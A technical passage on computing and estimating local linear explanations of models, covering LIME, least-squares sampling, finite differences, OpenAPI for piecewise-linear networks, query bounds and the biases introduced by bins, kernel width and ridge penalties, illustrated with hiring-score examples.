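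The dense least-squares fit is a different problem because it gives every feature a slope, so there is no subset to choose, and it averages the error over the whole neighbourhood instead of only the inputs that share one value. The NP^PP result therefore doesn't establish how hard the dense fit is, but the certificate argument applies to it directly. Koriche and colleagues use a least-squares measure, fidelity error, as a substitute for relevance error because they can estimate fidelity error from random queries.

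### When exact slopes are available

If the analyst knows that a model with ρ features is linear, ρ+1 queries are enough to find all the slopes. The analyst queries the model once at the original input, then once more for each feature, changing only that feature by any nonzero amount.

A model that is at most quadratic, like the hiring formula with the product term 0.1ab, needs only slightly more queries, two per feature, at equal distances on either side of the input. With the test mark fixed at 60, candidates with 4 and 6 years of experience score 62 and 78, so the slope is 16/2 = 8. Twelve features take 24 queries, with no need to compute the integral because the form of the model is known.

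With a few on/off features, the analyst can query any model on every combination and run an ordinary regression on all the results. At 1,000 queries a second, the queries take 4 seconds for 12 features, 17 minutes for 20 and 12 days for 30.

Decision trees and forests are also tractable for someone who can see their splits and leaf values. Van den Broeck and colleagues list them, along with linear regression, among the models whose average output is quick to compute when the inputs are independent. A tree sends each input to exactly one leaf, so its average output is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it. For a forest, the averages of the individual trees combine in the same way as their outputs. The method extends to numerical inputs if the neighbourhood is a box instead of a ball, because each leaf then covers a smaller box and the integral separates into one-dimensional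 integrals. The slope of 14.4 comes from a calculation like this with two leaves. An analyst who can only query the tree can't do this calculation, because they don't know where the tree splits.

For a neural network with open weights, backpropagation gives the exact gradient at one point. It runs the input through the layers, stores the intermediate values, and works back from the output, multiplying by each layer's derivatives. With one output, this takes only a few times as long as a single query, however many input variables there are. But an exact explanation of the neighbourhood requires averaging gradients over the ball, which is another integral in ρ dimensions.

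A linear map can reproduce a model's output exactly at one input without giving the model's slopes there. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) differentiates language models while treating some of their nonlinear factors as constants. For Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the resulting matrices reproduced the output for a given input with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶, but the ordinary Jacobian did not. Applied to x² at x = 3, the same method would hold one factor at 3 and give a coefficient of 3. Multiplying that coefficient by the input gives the correct output, 9, but the slope of x² at that point is 6.

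### Networks made of linear pieces

ReLU networks are a special case because the slopes are constant inside each piece. Take an invented network with two hidden units:

score = 3 · max(0, 2a + 0.1b − 12) + 5 · max(0, a − 6).

For the candidate with 5 years and a mark of 60, the expression in the first unit equals 4 and the one in the second equals −1, so the first unit is on and the second is off. Near this candidate the score is 3(2a + 0.1b − 12), with slopes of 6 points per year and 0.3 points per mark. These slopes are exact as long as 2a + 0.1b stays above 12 and a stays below 6.

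Chu and colleagues' OpenBox method does this for larger networks. It runs an input through the network, records which units are active, and multiplies the weight matrices with the inactive units set to zero. All inputs with the same pattern of active units form one convex region and share the same slopes. In tests on images of clothing, about half had the same explanation as their nearest neighbour. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) builds on the same product of active weights.

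*Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) showed how to recover such slopes without the weights. The method, OpenAPI, solves a system of linear equations for the slopes. With two inputs there are three unknowns, the two slopes and a constant, so three queries determine them if all three queries lie in the same piece. A fourth query checks whether they do.

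Suppose the analyst queries the candidate above (12 points), a version with 7 years (29 points) and a version with a mark of 70 (15 points). The equations give slopes of 8.5 for years and 0.3 for the mark, which predict 17.45 points for a fourth query with 5.5 years and a mark of 64. The network returns 16.2, so the queries can't all lie in one piece. OpenAPI then halves the range and draws new points. If a version with 5.5 years (15 points) replaces the one with 7 years, the slopes become 6 and 0.3, and the prediction for the fourth query is exactly 16.2, which matches the network's output.

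OpenAPI draws its points at random, so the probability that wrong slopes pass the check is zero. The sampling range has to adapt to each input because an input can lie arbitrarily close to the edge of its linear piece. In experiments on images with 784 pixels, OpenAPI always finished in fewer than 20 rounds, but each round takes 785 new queries, so one explanation could need almost 15,000 queries. With twelve features, a round takes only 13 new queries, while Hopkins and colleagues gave LIME 50 or 100 samples per explanation in their simulations.

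OpenAPI needs the model's class probabilities, which it converts to log-odds, because a classifier of this type is piecewise linear only on that scale. For a yes/no model, multiplying the slopes by p(1 − p), where p is now the predicted probability, converts them back to slopes of the probability. OpenAPI cannot be used with a service that returns only a decision. Rounding can also make the method fail, because after ten halvings the points are about a thousand times closer together than at the start, and an output rounded to two decimals may no longer change between them.

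Even when OpenAPI succeeds, its slopes describe only the piece that contains the input, not a neighbourhood that reaches into other pieces. That suits an analyst who needs the Jacobian to multiply explanations along a chain. The Jacobian is constant within each piece, which is also useful to people who want to copy a network. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) uses this constant Jacobian to extract information about individual units from queries.

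### Which obstacle applies to which model

| Model and access | Obstacles to the exact fit over a neighbourhood | What the analyst can get exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, queries only | None | All slopes, from ρ+1 queries |
| Any model with up to about 20 on/off features, queries only | None | All slopes, by enumeration |
| Decision tree or forest, fully open | None if the inputs vary independently | All slopes, from the leaves |
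| Decision tree or forest with many inputs, queries only | Access, dimension | Nothing in general |
| ReLU network, open weights | Dimension, hardness | Slopes of the piece containing the input |
| ReLU network, queries only | Access, dimension, hardness | The same slopes, if the outputs are precise enough |
| Other neural network, open weights | Dimension, hardness | Gradient at the input |
| Other neural network, queries only | Access, dimension, hardness | Nothing in general |

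Hopkins and colleagues are right to call the exact explanation "generally infeasible to compute". A typical commercial model is nonlinear, has a dozen or more numerical inputs and is open to outsiders only through queries. The limited access and the number of inputs are enough to rule out an exact calculation for such a model. More queries would not solve the problem, because no number of them determines the slopes of a model about which the analyst knows nothing else. The hardness results alone don't justify the claim, since they are about worst cases, which few hiring models resemble. Exact explanations can still be computed for some models that people use, including some in the first three rows of the table.

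## How the neighbourhood is sampled and the slopes are fitted

An analyst who can't compute the exact slopes can estimate them from a limited number of queries. Four common methods are fitting a linear function to random nearby points by least squares, running LIME, averaging the product of each displacement and the resulting change in output, and changing one feature at a time. All four need only black-box access, but their errors can differ greatly even with the same model and number of queries.

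### Least squares on random points

The analyst first draws N random points from the neighbourhood, a ball in twelve dimensions. For each point, the analyst draws twelve numbers from a Gaussian distribution, rescales them into a vector of length 1, and multiplies that vector by V^(1/12), where V is a random number between 0 and 1. This spreads the points evenly through the ball, and half of them end up more than 0.94δ from the candidate. It is also quicker than picking each coordinate at random between −1 and 1 and discarding the points outside the ball, because only about one point in 3,000 would fall inside.

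The analyst then queries the model at the original input **z** and at each displaced input **z** + δ**u**ᵢ, and records the changes in output, yᵢ = g(**z** + δ**u**ᵢ) − g(**z**). The estimated slopes ŵ are the ones that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − δ ŵ·**u**ᵢ)².

This is the problem that defines the exact local explanation, with the average over the whole ball replaced by a sum over N queries. Its solution is

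ŵ = (1/δ) (Σ **u**ᵢ**u**ᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ **u**ᵢyᵢ.

For a model with ρ inputs, the method needs at least ρ displaced queries plus the original one. The hiring model has twelve inputs, so it requires at least 13 queries. With fewer, infinitely many linear functions fit the data perfectly. C-LIME is the same method with Gaussian displacements and a free intercept.

### How the error depends on the number of queries

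The size of the error is easiest to derive with one input. Let d be the displacement, w the exact slope, and r the misfit, the part of the change in output that the best line doesn't capture, so that y = wd + r. The least-squares slope is Σdᵢyᵢ / Σdᵢ². Substituting for y gives

ŵ − w = Σdᵢrᵢ / Σdᵢ².

Let τ be the typical (root-mean-square) size of the misfit. The numerator adds up N random terms that partly cancel, so its typical size is about τ√(N·Var(d)). The denominator is about N·Var(d). The standard error, the typical size of the error in the slope, is therefore τ/√(N·Var(d)).

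With ρ inputs, each coordinate of a random displacement in the ball has variance δ²/(ρ+2). The standard error of each slope is then about

(τ/δ) · √((ρ+2)/N).

The factor ρ+2 appears because each query shares its displacement among all the inputs. With ρ = 12 and δ = 0.2, a query typically moves each input by only about 0.053, which makes the effect of any one input harder to see.

With N = 50 queries and a misfit of τ = 0.01, the standard error is 0.05 × √(14/50), or about 0.026. If the true slope is 0.1, the typical error is about a quarter of the slope. Reducing the standard error to 0.0026 takes 5,000 queries, because a tenfold reduction always requires a hundred times as many queries.

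The formula underestimates the standard error when N is close to the number of inputs, because it replaces the denominator with its average. If the displacements are Gaussian and the misfit is unrelated to them, the exact calculation has N − ρ − 1 in place of N. This raises the standard error from 0.026 to 0.031 for 50 queries, and from 0.05 to 0.19 for 14 queries.

The formula also assumes that the misfit is unrelated to the displacement, which is rarely exactly true. Suppose the only curvature in a twelve-input model comes from the product of two inputs, like the term 0.1ab in the hiring formula. The misfit is then largest when both of those inputs move far. With many queries, the errors in their slopes are about 53% larger than the formula predicts, and the errors in the other ten slopes are about 12% smaller.

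The misfit depends on the radius as well as the model. In a smooth model it comes mostly from curvature and is roughly proportional to δ², so halving a small radius cuts τ to a quarter and halves the standard error. If the misfit comes from rounding or from randomness in the outputs, τ stays the same and halving the radius doubles the standard error.

### LIME's procedure

LIME describes each altered input by the pieces of the original it keeps. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2022) illustrates the standard procedure for images with a photograph that a neural network labels as a trailer truck. The photograph consists of 268,203 numbers, far too many to give each one a slope, so LIME first divides the image into 65 patches of similar pixels, called superpixels.

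LIME then makes 5,000 altered copies of the image. In each copy, every patch has an even chance of being left as it is or switched off, which means filled with its average colour. For each copy, a list of 65 ones and zeros records which patches are on. LIME runs the network once on each copy, and this usually takes most of the computing time.

Before fitting, LIME gives each copy a weight that depends on its similarity to the original:

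π = exp(−D²/(2ν²)), with D = 1 − √(share of patches still on).

The bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default. A copy's weight is almost 1 with one patch off, 0.50 with half the patches off, and 0.02 with nine tenths off. But random switching rarely produces copies close to the original. With 65 patches, about 95% of the copies have between 25 and 40 patches off, which gives them weights between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. The explanation of the truck therefore depends almost entirely on copies that have lost a third or more of their patches.

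Finally, LIME fits the coefficients β by weighted ridge regression, minimising

Σ πᵢ(yᵢ − β·**z**ᵢ)² + λ‖β‖².

Here **z**ᵢ is the list of ones and zeros for a copy, with an extra 1 for the intercept, and yᵢ is the network's output for that copy. The last term is a penalty that pulls large coefficients towards zero, and λ is 1 by default. The penalty and the choice of bandwidth can both cause errors that remain however many copies LIME makes.

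The original procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues differs in a few steps. It first picks at random how many pieces to keep, and then which ones. To keep the explanation short, it selects K features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It then fits the coefficients of the selected features by weighted least squares without a ridge penalty. With 5,000 samples, the procedure explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. One explanation for a large image network took around ten minutes.

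A small example shows what the weights do. Suppose a model scores a cover letter with two phrases, "managed a team" and "fluent in German". The letter scores 0.9 with both phrases, 0.5 with only the first, 0.4 with only the second and 0.3 with neither. If all four versions count equally, the best fit gives the phrases coefficients of 0.35 and 0.25, each equal to the average score with the phrase minus the average score without it. With LIME's default weights, the version with neither phrase has a weight of 0.0003, so the other three versions determine the fit. Ignoring the ridge penalty, the coefficients become 0.5 and 0.4, which are the drops in score from deleting each phrase from the full letter.

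Garreau and Mardaoui proved that if the model's outputs are bounded and the ridge penalty is omitted, the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. They also derived an explicit formula for those values.

### Direct averaging

The exact slopes are also equal to an average over the ball, so the analyst can estimate them by averaging over N random points:

ŵ = (1/N) Σ ((ρ+2)/δ) · **u**ᵢ · (g(**z** + δ**u**ᵢ) − g(**z**)).

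The method doesn't require inverting a matrix, and it gives an answer for any number of queries, even one displaced point for twelve features. The estimate is also unbiased, meaning its average over all possible draws is exactly right, whatever N is.

Subtracting g(**z**) leaves that average unchanged but greatly reduces the error. For example, a linear model with twelve inputs might have an output of 0.7 at **z** and a gradient of length 1. With 50 points and a radius of 0.2, the typical error without the subtraction is about 6.4, more than six times the length of the gradient. This error grows without limit as the radius shrinks. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out the same problem for Gaussian and fixed-length displacements in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*. They study how to estimate gradients for programs that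 search for the best input of a function they can only query.

Even with the subtraction, averaging has an error that least squares avoids. Suppose that the hiring model is exactly linear, with 8 points per year of experience and 10 points per ten marks on the test. Each displacement is one year, up or down, and ten marks, up or down. The analyst happens to draw these three:

| Years | Tens of marks | Change in score | Years × change | Tens of marks × change |
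|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +18 | 18 | 18 |
| +1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | −18 | 18 | 18 |
| Average | | | 11.3 | 12.7 |

In this neighbourhood, each displacement has size 1 in each unit, so the averages need no rescaling. They give slopes of 11.3 and 12.7 instead of 8 and 10. In two of the three draws, years and marks moved in the same direction, so averaging attributes part of the effect of each to the other. Least squares accounts for how the displacements are related and recovers 8 and 10 exactly from the same three queries.

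In general, averaging on a linear model returns the true slopes multiplied by the matrix ((ρ+2)/N) Σ**u**ᵢ**u**ᵢᵀ. This matrix equals the identity on average, but not in any particular sample. The expected squared error, relative to the squared length of the true slopes, is

((ρ+2)²/(ρ+4) − 1) / N.

For twelve inputs and 50 displaced points, this is 11.25/50 = 0.225, which corresponds to a relative error of about 47%. Reducing the error to 10% takes 1,125 points, and 1% takes 112,500. With least squares, 12 displaced points are enough for zero error, because a linear model has no misfit and twelve random displacements are almost surely linearly independent. The radius doesn't affect either result.

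The estimation error depends on the estimator as well as on the model. If the model is linear and its outputs are noise-free, the error of least squares is always zero, while the error of averaging varies from sample to sample. When the model curves strongly, the choice of method matters less, because the misfit affects both. Suppose all twelve slopes are 0.1, with 50 points, δ = 0.2 and τ = 0.01 as before. The typical error per slope is then about 0.03 for least squares and 0.054 for averaging.

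Berahas and colleagues derive a similar formula for Gaussian displacements, with a relative squared error of (ρ+1)/N on a linear function. When they tested the method on a linear function with 32 inputs, using 128 random directions, the relative error was below 50% only about half the time. They conclude that averaging over random directions has no theoretical or practical advantage for standard optimisation methods, though they allow that the randomness might help in some noisy problems. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019) also finds that sample averaging is less efficient than solving for the slopes.

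### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest estimator changes one feature at a time, as in the exact calculations for linear and quadratic models. A forward difference moves each feature by a step h in one direction, which takes ρ+1 queries. A central difference moves each feature by h in both directions, which takes 2ρ queries. Neither method uses randomly chosen points.

For a smooth curved model, the error of a forward difference is proportional to the step size, while the error of a central difference is proportional to the step size squared, because the curvature on the two sides cancels. Smaller steps are therefore more accurate until rounding or noise in the outputs becomes the larger source of error.

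Berahas and colleagues work out the best compromise for the step size h. If each output can be wrong by up to ε and a slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error of a forward difference is at most Lh/2 + 2ε/h. This bound is smallest at h = 2√(ε/L). If a model rounds its scores to two decimals, so that ε = 0.005, and L = 1, the best step is 0.14 and the error in a slope can still be as large as 0.14. For a central difference the bound is Mh²/6 + ε/h, where M is the most a second derivative can change per unit of distance. With the same rounding and M = 1, the best step is 0.25 and the bound falls to 0.03. For models that round their outputs, the 11 extra queries that a central difference needs for twelve features are worth making.

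Finite differences, however, estimate the gradient rather than the best fit over a neighbourhood. For the candidate just below the ten-point jump at 5 years, the exact fitted slope was 14.4. With a step of half a year, the forward difference is 20 and the central difference is 10. With a step of 0.05 years, both are zero.

Finite differences also miss effects that appear only when several features change together. Suppose a model adds ten points to the score of any candidate with more than 5 years of experience and more than 60 marks, and this candidate has exactly 5 and 60. Changing only one feature never triggers the bonus, so both finite differences are zero. The best linear fit over a ball with a radius of one unit (a year or ten marks) has a slope of 4.2 points per unit for each feature. Central differences are probably the better choice for estimating the Jacobian, but detecting the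 effects of joint changes requires points away from the axes.

| Method | Queries for ρ inputs | What it estimates | Relative error on a linear model with 12 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on random points | ρ+1 or more | Best linear fit over the neighbourhood | None |
| LIME | Chosen by the user (5,000 by default for images) | Weighted fit over on/off versions | Small, from the ridge penalty |
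| Direct averaging | 2 or more | Best linear fit over the neighbourhood | 47% with 50 displaced points |
| Forward differences | ρ+1 | Gradient, as the step shrinks | None |
| Central differences | 2ρ | Gradient, as the step shrinks | None |

All these methods need only the model's outputs, though LIME also needs a sensible way to switch a feature off. An analyst with white-box access can use SmoothGrad instead. For a linear model, a single gradient gives all the slopes exactly.

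### Guarantees on the number of queries

The standard-error formula requires a value for τ, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. Several researchers have proved guarantees that need only general assumptions about the model, but these usually require far more queries.

Berahas and colleagues calculate how many random directions are enough to keep the relative error below a chosen limit. For 12 inputs, a 50% error limit and a 90% chance of success, their simplified bounds come to about 17,300 Gaussian directions or 6,000 directions of fixed length. Finite differences need 12 displaced points for the same accuracy. These bounds assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate and is large compared with the noise in the outputs. They are upper limits, so fewer directions may be enough in practice.

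Agarwal and colleagues prove a guarantee for C-LIME. They assume that the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1 and that the displacements are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ for every feature. With probability at least 1 − p, the estimated slopes are within a distance e of the exact ones if the number of queries is at least

C · ρ ln(ρ/p) / min(eσ², eσ³/‖**z**‖, ‖**z**‖, 1/σ²)².

They don't give a value for the constant C. If it were 1, then twelve features, σ = 0.2, an input of length 1, an error of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success would require about 100 million queries. They prove a much smaller bound for SmoothGrad, C(G/e)² ln(ρ/p), where G is the greatest length of the gradient. With C and G both set to 1 and the same accuracy, this bound is about 550 gradients. Each gradient contains information about all twelve features, while a query returns only one number.

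The C-LIME bound depends on the length of the input, ‖**z**‖, but this comes from the method of proof, since the slopes of a fit with an intercept don't depend on where the zero of each scale is. The bound also increases as the neighbourhood shrinks, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found in their experiments that both methods converged faster with a smaller variance. The standard-error formula, which divides the misfit by σ, may explain the difference. Their theorem allows any function with bounded outputs, so the misfit could stay large at every radius, and a smaller σ would then increase the error. The neural networks in their experiments were presumably smooth enough for the misfit to shrink faster than σ.

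### Choosing a few features

Koriche and colleagues give two algorithms for finding their sparse, anchored explanations, which have at most k nonzero coefficients. They draw each sample by flipping each on/off feature independently with the same probability. The probability depends on a parameter they also call σ, but here a larger σ means a smaller neighbourhood. Each feature flips half the time at σ = 0, 27% of the time at σ = 1, and 5% of the time at σ = 3.

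Their exact algorithm solves the fitting problem with a mixed integer programming solver, which handles yes/no choices and continuous quantities together. Each feature has one yes/no choice, which determines whether its coefficient may differ from zero. The solver looks for the combination of choices and coefficients with the smallest average squared error over the samples. If it finishes, it has proved that no other combination does better on those samples.

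The number of samples that guarantees a good result doesn't depend on σ. It grows with the fourth power of k+1 but only with the logarithm of the number of features. For k = 5, 100 features, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it is about 2.9 million, and doubling the number of features adds 13%. The guarantee assumes that the model's outputs and the coefficients lie between −1 and 1. These limits bound the error on any single sample, however local the neighbourhood is.

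But the guarantee covers the average error of the fitted function, not the accuracy of its coefficients. At σ = 3, a given feature flips in only about 47 of 1,000 samples, compared with 500 at σ = 0. If the misfit is the same size, the standard error of that feature's coefficient is 2.35 times as large as at σ = 0. A wrong coefficient on a feature that rarely flips adds little to the average error, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if that feature changed.

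The faster algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, avoids the search through combinations. It starts with a constant function equal to the model's output at the original input, then repeats two steps. First, it adjusts all the coefficients in the direction that reduces the average squared error fastest. Then it replaces the result with the nearest function that has at most k nonzero coefficients and still matches the original output. Koriche and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds.

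For this algorithm, the required number of samples does depend on σ, growing as e^(2σ) when σ is large. Part of the requirement is multiplied by cosh⁴(σ/2), which is 1.6 at σ = 1, 5.7 at σ = 2 and 31 at σ = 3. Each adjustment relies on how the average error changes with the coefficients, which is harder to measure when features rarely flip. Koriche and colleagues say a more careful proof could reduce the dependence on σ.

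The two algorithms, an exact solver and a faster alternative, were tested on neural networks trained on 16 public datasets with 12 to 1,652 on/off features. With 5,000 samples and five coefficients, their average squared errors were the same to three decimals on 12 of the datasets. The exact solver proved its answer optimal for every input it explained on datasets with up to 69 features. On datasets with 149 or more, it did so within the two-minute limit for only 2 of 60 inputs. The faster algorithm never took more than 0.15 seconds, although it ran on a graphics processor and the solver did not.

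Koriche and colleagues also varied the number of samples from 100 to 100,000 on four of the datasets. The relevance error fell steeply at first, then levelled off at 1,000 samples on two datasets and at 5,000 on the other two. The guarantee for the faster algorithm requires about 10¹¹ samples on one of these datasets for a tolerance of 0.01. Such guarantees are useful for showing how the required number of samples grows, but not for choosing how many queries to make.

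The coefficients can keep changing after the fit has stopped visibly improving. For the dense least-squares fit, sampling raises the average squared error of the fitted function by only about ρ/N times τ². With twelve features and 1,000 queries, that is 1.2% of the squared misfit, too little to notice on a graph. Yet the standard error of each slope still halves when the analyst goes from 1,000 to 4,000 queries. An analyst who needs accurate slopes should therefore check their standard errors, which can be estimated from the residuals of the fit without extra queries.

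## Errors that more samples do not remove

Extra queries make an explanation steadier, but not always more accurate. As the number of queries N grows, the slopes estimated by a sampling method converge to fixed values, its large-sample limit. For least squares on random points from the ball, this limit is the exact local explanation. Other methods can have a different limit, and their error then has two parts: the distance from the estimate to the limit, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the distance from the limit to the exact local explanation, which does not depend on N.

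### Bins in tabular LIME

Tabular LIME, the version of LIME for tables of numbers, divides each feature's range into bins. By default there are four, each holding a quarter of the training data. To alter a candidate, LIME picks a bin at random for each feature and then a value inside that bin. The linear function receives only a 1 or a 0 in place of each value, with 1 meaning that the value is in the same bin as the original candidate's.

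Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived the large-sample limit of this procedure, ignoring the ridge penalty. For a linear model, each coefficient tends to the model's slope multiplied by the difference between the average value in the candidate's own bin and the average over the other bins.

Suppose that test marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that the model gives one point per mark. The four bins have average marks of 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. A candidate with a mark of 55 is in the third bin, and the other three bins average 45.8, so the coefficient is 62.5 − 45.8 = 16.7. The coefficient is very different for candidates in other bins, or if the marks are divided into five bins instead of four.

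| Candidate's mark | True slope | Limit with four bins | Limit with five bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −50 | −50 |
| 45 | 1 | −16.7 | 0 |
| 55 | 1 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 90 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The −16.7 correctly shows that marks between 25 and 50 lead to lower scores than marks elsewhere. Anyone who reads it as a slope will wrongly conclude that a higher mark would hurt this candidate. Candidates with marks of 51 and 74 get the same explanation, but a candidate with 49 gets the opposite one.

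The zeros in the last column are more serious, because the feature disappears from the explanation even though it matters as much as before. Garreau and von Luxburg reproduced this effect with the real software, using a linear model with ten features and 5,000 samples per explanation. For an input near the middle of the data, changing from four bins to five moved every coefficient close to zero.

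If the model ignores a feature completely, its coefficient provably converges to zero as the number of samples grows, whatever the model's form. So once sampling noise is ruled out, a clearly nonzero coefficient is evidence that the model uses the feature, but a coefficient near zero is not evidence that the model ignores it.

### Kernel width

The kernel width, which is the bandwidth of LIME's weights, can also make a feature disappear from the explanation. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) showed this in an earlier analysis of a slightly simplified tabular LIME.

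Their test model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that had no effect. With a width of 1 and 10,000 samples, the coefficients of the first two features were about 11.4 and −4.1, and the others were zero apart from sampling noise. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient also fell to zero, but the first did not. They describe the coefficients as proportional to the gradient, but the constant of proportionality differs between features. Two features with equally strong effects can therefore get coefficients that differ almost threefold in size, or one of them can get a coefficient of zero.

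In the test-mark example, suppose now that marks follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and that the candidate has 62. The candidate's bin runs from 50 to 63.5, with midpoint 56.7. In the simplified version, the weights depend on the distance in marks, so the weighted samples also follow a Gaussian distribution. Its centre moves from near 62 towards 50 as the kernel widens, and at a width of about 17.7 marks it is exactly at the midpoint of the bin. The weighted average mark inside the bin then equals the weighted average outside it, so the coefficient is zero even if the model's output rises by 100 points per mark.

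By default, the software measures distance differently, by counting the features that landed in another bin. Garreau and von Luxburg found that with weights based on this distance, the width has no effect on the explanation's coefficients when the model being explained is linear. It still matters for nonlinear models. In their test on a model trained on wine data, changing the width reversed the sign of one coefficient.

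The default width is given as √(0.75d) for d features, which is 3 for a hiring model with twelve. An altered candidate then has a weight of 0.51 even if all twelve features fall in different bins from the original's. Only about one sample in 17 million shares all twelve bins with the original. A feature's coefficient is therefore barely local. It is close to the difference, across the whole dataset, between the model's average output when the feature is in the candidate's bin and its average output when the feature is in any other bin.

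A local linear explanation can give a feature a nonzero coefficient where the model is flat. Suppose a decision tree gives a 10-point bonus to candidates who are in the second quarter for experience and the top quarter for test marks, and zero to everyone else. For a candidate in the second quarter for experience and the bottom quarter for marks, no small change affects the score. If all samples are weighted equally, experience still gets a coefficient of 2.5, because a quarter of the altered candidates in the second quarter for experience happen to be in the top quarter for marks. Garreau and von Luxburg consider such artefacts undesirable, but expect them to be less visible when there are many features.

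A narrower kernel would make the comparison more local but leave few samples with any weight. Garreau and von Luxburg state that all coefficients go to zero as the width approaches zero. Without a penalty, this can't be true in the large-sample limit, because their formula for linear models doesn't contain the width. The ridge penalty more likely caused the zeros in their experiments, because it dominates the fit once the weights are tiny.

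### The limit for images

LIME's version for images switches patches on or off instead of using bins. Garreau and Mardaoui derived the limit of its coefficients. When the kernel is very wide, a patch's coefficient in that limit equals the model's average output with the patch on minus its average output with the patch off, with the other patches varying at random.

Suppose a detector returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. If the shape covers p patches, the linear explanation gives each a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). With four patches this is 0.125, because the other three are all on in only one out of eight randomly sampled copies. But switching off any one of the four in the original image would change the output from 1 to 0. The explanation identifies the right patches but understates the effect of removing one by a factor of eight.

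The colour used to fill a switched-off patch, normally the patch's own average, can also hide a feature. If the network recognises a road sign partly by a plain red area, filling that area with its average colour changes nothing. The area's coefficient will then be near zero, and sampling more copies of the image won't correct it. Garreau and Mardaoui mention this possibility.

They also found that, for sufficiently smooth models, LIME's coefficient for a patch was similar to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. Integrated Gradients averages the model's gradients along a straight line from a reference image to the original and multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel. For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so both methods give each pixel's slope times its difference from the reference, added up over the patch. These sums measure contributions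 rather than slopes, so if the reference is black, a dark patch can have a small coefficient even if the model is very sensitive to it.

### Choosing the radius when outputs are rounded

Least squares on small random displacements avoids the problems of bins and patches, but it requires choosing a radius. If the target is the Jacobian, a large radius causes smoothing bias, while a small one makes the estimate sensitive to noise or rounding in the outputs.

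For a smooth model, the smoothing bias in one slope is about bδ², where b depends on the model's curvature. Let η be the typical size of the noise in one output. If the fit has a free intercept and the noise is the main source of misfit, the expected squared error of the slope is roughly

(ρ+2)η²/(Nδ²) + b²δ⁴.

The error is smallest when the radius δ satisfies δ⁶ = (ρ+2)η²/(2Nb²), where ρ is the number of inputs, N is the number of queries and η is the typical size of the error in the model's output. A model that rounds to two decimals has errors between −0.005 and 0.005, so η is 0.01/√12, or about 0.003. With twelve inputs, 50 queries and b = 1, the best radius is about 0.10.

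| Radius δ | Noise error, 50 queries | Smoothing bias | Total error, 50 queries | Total error, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.159 | 0.0001 | 0.159 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.0025 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.16 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

At a radius of 0.2, making a hundred times as many queries barely changes the total error. To benefit from extra queries, the analyst also has to reduce the radius. Reducing the best achievable total error tenfold takes a thousand times as many queries and a radius about a third as large. A hundred times as many queries would be enough to reduce the sampling error alone tenfold at a fixed radius.

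The analyst rarely knows b, but the best radius isn't very sensitive to it. If b were 0.1 instead of 1, the best radius would be 0.22. The analyst can check a choice of radius by fitting the slopes at two or three radii. If the slopes differ by much more than their standard errors, the larger radius is probably causing noticeable bias.

The formula treats rounding as random noise, which is reasonable only if the outputs vary by at least a rounding step or so. Suppose all twelve slopes are 0.1 and the unrounded output is 0.702. Within a radius of 0.005, the output changes by less than 0.002, so every query returns 0.70. All the estimated slopes are zero, and so are their standard errors, because a flat function fits the data perfectly. More queries don't help, since the exact fit to the rounded outputs also has zero slopes.

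If another candidate's unrounded output is 0.705, on a rounding boundary, about half the queries return 0.70 and half return 0.71. The fitted slopes at the same radius are then about 0.88 instead of 0.1. The table's first row, with a radius of 0.01, describes random noise much better than rounding, so it is unreliable for a model that rounds its output.

### Ridge penalties and short explanations

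For uncorrelated features, a ridge penalty multiplies each coefficient by S/(S + λ), where λ is the penalty and S is the weighted sum of that feature's squared deviations from its average. Garreau and von Luxburg fitted a linear model 100 times, with 5,000 samples each time. The default penalty of 1 had no visible effect, but a penalty of 1,000 noticeably shrank the coefficients.

LIME's default penalty is harmless for on/off features because they vary a lot. With 5,000 samples, S is in the hundreds and the coefficients shrink by well under 1%. But when the samples are small numerical displacements, S can be much smaller. With 50 queries, twelve inputs and a radius of 0.2, it is only 0.14, and a penalty of 1 reduces each slope to an eighth of its value, so 0.1 becomes 0.0125. An analyst who applies the default penalty to small shifts in the original units will conclude that the model hardly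 responds to anything.

More queries remove this bias if the penalty stays fixed. With 5,000 queries, each slope keeps 93% of its value. But some software averages the squared errors before adding the penalty, which is equivalent to increasing the penalty in proportion to the number of queries, so the shrinkage stays the same however many are used.

Limiting an explanation to a few features also causes errors that more samples do not remove. If a model has twelve equal slopes of 0.1 and the explanation may contain only five, the other seven features get zero, an error of 100% for each. The five remaining slopes are unaffected if the samples vary each feature independently, but if the features are correlated in the samples, those slopes also include part of the effect of the omitted features.

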